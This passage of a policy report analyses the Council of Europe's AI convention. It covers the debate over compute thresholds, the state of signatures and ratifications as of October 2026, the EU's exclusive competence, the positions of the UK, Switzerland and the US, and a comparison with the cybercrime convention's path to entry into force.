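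Frontier AI shares some features with CFCs. A few companies make the most capable models, and they need large quantities of specialised chips that inspectors could count. The ozone example shows that general principles can lead to strict limits quickly when the main producing countries want them. It is much weaker evidence that the principles make those countries want limits.

### Would numerical limits last?

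The main argument for leaving numerical thresholds out of a treaty is that they become outdated. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. But developers keep finding algorithms that achieve the same capability with less computing power. A treaty that had copied the 2023 threshold could therefore eventually fail to cover some of the models it was meant to cover.

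This problem affects general rules less. The convention's drafters defined AI systems broadly and covered their whole lifecycle so that the text would remain valid as the technology changed.

The reply is that these general rules have lasted partly because they do not constrain any developer. A country could comply with every article and still let its companies train models of any size and capability. Numerical limits become outdated, which is a good reason not to fix them permanently, but treaties can provide for revision. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds every party without a new ratification. MIRI's draft tries to deal with better algorithms more directly by prohibiting some of the research that produces them, although compliance with that ban would be harder to verify than the number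 of chips in a building.

Limits on computing power are also useful even if no single threshold identifies every dangerous model. Training the most capable models still takes a great deal of computing power, so restricting it would probably slow developers down. The EU's AI Act already uses a computing threshold, which the European Commission can change. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers would have these duties in the EU even without the convention.

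## Who has signed and ratified, and when could the convention enter into force?

Twenty states and the EU have signed the convention, but only the EU has ratified it. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch government's register for the Council of Europe treaty listed these signatories:

| Group | Signed on 5 September 2024 | Signed later |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members (15) | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom | Montenegro (5 November 2024), Liechtenstein (27 February 2025), Switzerland (27 March 2025), Ukraine (15 May 2025), Bosnia and Herzegovina (9 December 2025), Armenia (27 January 2026), North Macedonia (8 May 2026), Albania (15 June 2026) |
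| Other states (5) | Israel, United States | Canada and Japan (both 11 February 2025), Uruguay (2 September 2025) |
| European Union | EU | |

Fifteen of the 21 had signed by the end of March 2025. Since then new signatures have arrived about once every three months.

A Council of Europe leaflet describes the signatories as "including all G7 members". This is true only if the EU's signature counts for France, Germany and Italy, none of which has signed separately. Some websites wrongly state that the convention entered into force in 2025. It could not have, because nobody had ratified it by then.

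### How many ratifications are missing?

The EU's ratification counts towards the five that Article 30 requires, but the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe. The convention therefore needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. Norway, Iceland, Moldova and Canada would be enough, because the first three are member states.

If four states, three of them Council of Europe members, deposited their ratifications in Strasbourg on 15 December 2026, the three-month period would end on 15 March 2027 and the convention would enter into force on 1 April. Any other day in December would give the same result, while deposits in January would move the date to 1 May. If the four ratified at different times, the three months would run from the last deposit. Under Article 30(4), a signatory that ratified later would have its own three-month wait.

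Little would happen immediately after the convention entered into force. If it did so on 1 April 2027, the Conference of the Parties would have until April 2028 to adopt its rules of procedure by consensus. The first Parties' reports would be due by April 2029, more than four and a half years after the signing ceremony in Vilnius.

### Why no EU country has signed separately

All 27 EU countries belong to the Council of Europe, so three of them could in principle have supplied the member-state ratifications. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) explains why they have not. Under EU law, only the EU may conclude an international agreement that could affect its common rules or alter their scope. The convention and the AI Act largely overlap, so the Commission concluded that "only the Union should become a party".

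National security remains each EU country's own responsibility, but this does not seem to give those countries a reason to join as well, because both the convention and the AI Act exempt it and the proposal would have the Commission take no position on the subject at the Conference of the Parties.

This leaves 19 Council of Europe members that can ratify for themselves. Fifteen have signed, and Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not. The three member-state ratifications still needed have to come from these 19, which include some of Europe's smallest countries and Ukraine, which is at war. The EU's ratification counts only once, even though its AI law applies in 27 countries.

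The Commission's proposal could still let EU countries join the convention alongside the EU. The Commission will propose allowing this if the EU cannot get the 27 votes it wants in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member country. But the Parties will settle the voting rules only after the convention enters into force, so this option is unlikely to help bring it into force.

The EU took 20 months to ratify, even though it already had a detailed AI law. The Commission published its proposal to ratify on 3 June 2025, nine months after the EU had signed. National governments could approve ratification by a qualified majority, so no single country had a veto, but they also needed the European Parliament's consent. Parliament consented on 11 March 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions. The EU then ratified on 15 May, during a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău,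 Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

### Where the other signatories stand

The British government has not committed to a date for ratifying the convention. On 23 June 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked when it would ratify and how it would implement the convention, given its own statement that "existing laws and measures will be enhanced" after ratification. In her reply, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister gave no date and named no new measures. She said that the convention was flexible, created no new human rights obligations and gave states broad discretion, including over whether to regulate sector by sector. If she is right, Britain has little to change before it ratifies, and the delay probably has more to do with priorities than with legal obstacles.

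Switzerland expects ratification to involve more work. On 12 February 2025, six weeks before signing, its government decided to ratify. According to Swiss OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from the federal communications office, officials are drafting an act with rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. The government had aimed to have a draft ready for consultation by the end of 2026, but it has now scheduled the consultation for spring 2027. It must then revise the draft and take it through parliament, and opponents may be able to force a referendum, so ratification before 2028 looks unlikely.

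Swiss ratification is slow partly because the government wants its laws to comply before it accepts the treaty's duties. A country that decided its laws already complied could ratify much sooner, and its ratification would count just as much towards entry into force.

Three other signatories, Moldova, Canada and Israel, have said they are trying to speed up ratification. They described their efforts in April at the first meeting of the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), which replaced CAI in January 2026. CDNET looks after the convention until the Conference of the Parties exists, according to the Council of Europe's *New Committee Established*. The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) on the April session gives no target dates for the three ratifications. Even if all three countries ratified, Moldova would be the only member state to have done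 so, and the convention would still need two more member states.

This was still more than CAI had heard at its last meeting, in November 2025. Canada, Georgia, Israel and Ukraine described their national work on AI there, but the Council of Europe's report of the meeting mentions ratification only in connection with the EU.

Some signatories are preparing to apply the convention before they are bound by it. Ukraine, for example, has tested HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's optional risk assessment method, in a government programme for AI and blockchain start-ups. When it signed, Ukraine declared that the convention would not apply in territory under Russian occupation until Ukraine regained full control of its borders.

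Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein had not ratified by late October 2026 either, but they may find ratification easier than most. They take part in the EU's single market through the European Economic Area, and the EU intends the AI Act to apply there too. Once it does, they could implement the convention in much the same way as the EU.

### The United States

The United States signed under President Biden, and President Trump's administration has shown no enthusiasm for international rules on AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. His statement makes early ratification unlikely, although he was not speaking about this convention, which leaves control with national governments. The United States has not withdrawn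 its signature, and a later president could still seek ratification.

The United States could join the convention in two main ways. The president could submit it to the Senate, where two-thirds of the senators present would have to approve it. Alternatively, a president who believed that existing law already covered the duties could try to join without a Senate vote, as the Obama administration did in 2013 with the Minamata Convention, a treaty on mercury pollution. The second route is conceivable because American negotiators in Strasbourg insisted on duties that the executive could largely carry out alone, although senators might object.

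Article 33 also lets federal countries limit their obligations to what their constitutional division of powers permits, as long as the convention applies to the central government. This is the only reservation the treaty allows. Where a provision falls within the powers of the individual states, the federal government only has to inform them of it, with a favourable opinion, and encourage them to act. This would matter in the United States because states such as California and Colorado have passed AI laws, and the federal government would not have to make other states do the same.

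### Is this slow for a Council of Europe treaty?

The Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime is a useful comparison because it had the same threshold and waiting period. It opened for signature in Budapest on 23 November 2001, and 30 states signed that day. Albania ratified first, in June 2002, followed by Croatia, Estonia and Hungary. Lithuania was the fifth to ratify, in March 2004, and the convention entered into force on 1 July 2004, a little over 31 months after opening.

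The AI convention is well behind the cybercrime convention's pace of ratification. Twenty-five months after opening for signature, it had one ratification, while the cybercrime convention had four at the same point. To enter into force as quickly, the AI convention would need all four remaining ratifications by the end of December 2026.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania were outside the EU when they ratified. They have since joined, so under the Commission's reasoning none of them could ratify the AI convention now. The countries most like them today are the candidates for EU membership, seven of which have signed: Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine. Most of these seven are adapting their laws to the EU's, which should make the convention easier to implement.

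States also had a more practical reason to ratify the cybercrime convention, because it helps Parties' police obtain electronic evidence from other countries. The AI convention offers its Parties an exchange of information and a voice in the Conference, which are weaker incentives for a busy parliament.

A convention can start slowly and still gain many parties. The cybercrime convention now has about 80, although the United States did not ratify it until 2006, Britain until 2011, Japan until 2012 and Canada until 2015. The AI convention could still enter into force in 2027 if a few small member states ratify quickly. But in April 2026 Moldova was the only member state that reported trying to speed up ratification, so 2028 or later seems at least as likely.

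### Who else could join?

The convention is open for signature by member states, the EU and the non-member states that helped to draft it. Of the eleven such non-member states listed by the Council of Europe, five have signed, while Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru have not. These six can sign at any time without an invitation. Their ratifications would count towards the five needed for the convention to enter into force, but not towards the three that must come from member states.

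Every other country has to wait until the convention is in force. Under Article 31, the Committee of Ministers can then vote to invite the country, after consulting the Parties and obtaining their unanimous consent. An invited country joins by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification but requires no earlier signature. The convention would apply to it after the usual three-month wait.

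South Korea and Egypt would have to take this route. Both asked for observer status at CDNET in 2026 and described the convention as a valuable reference for their own policies, but this does not commit either country to joining.

China would also need an invitation. Only Parties can formally block one, so a signatory that has not ratified cannot. The EU, as a Party, could block China's invitation, but the United States could only lobby against it unless it ratified.
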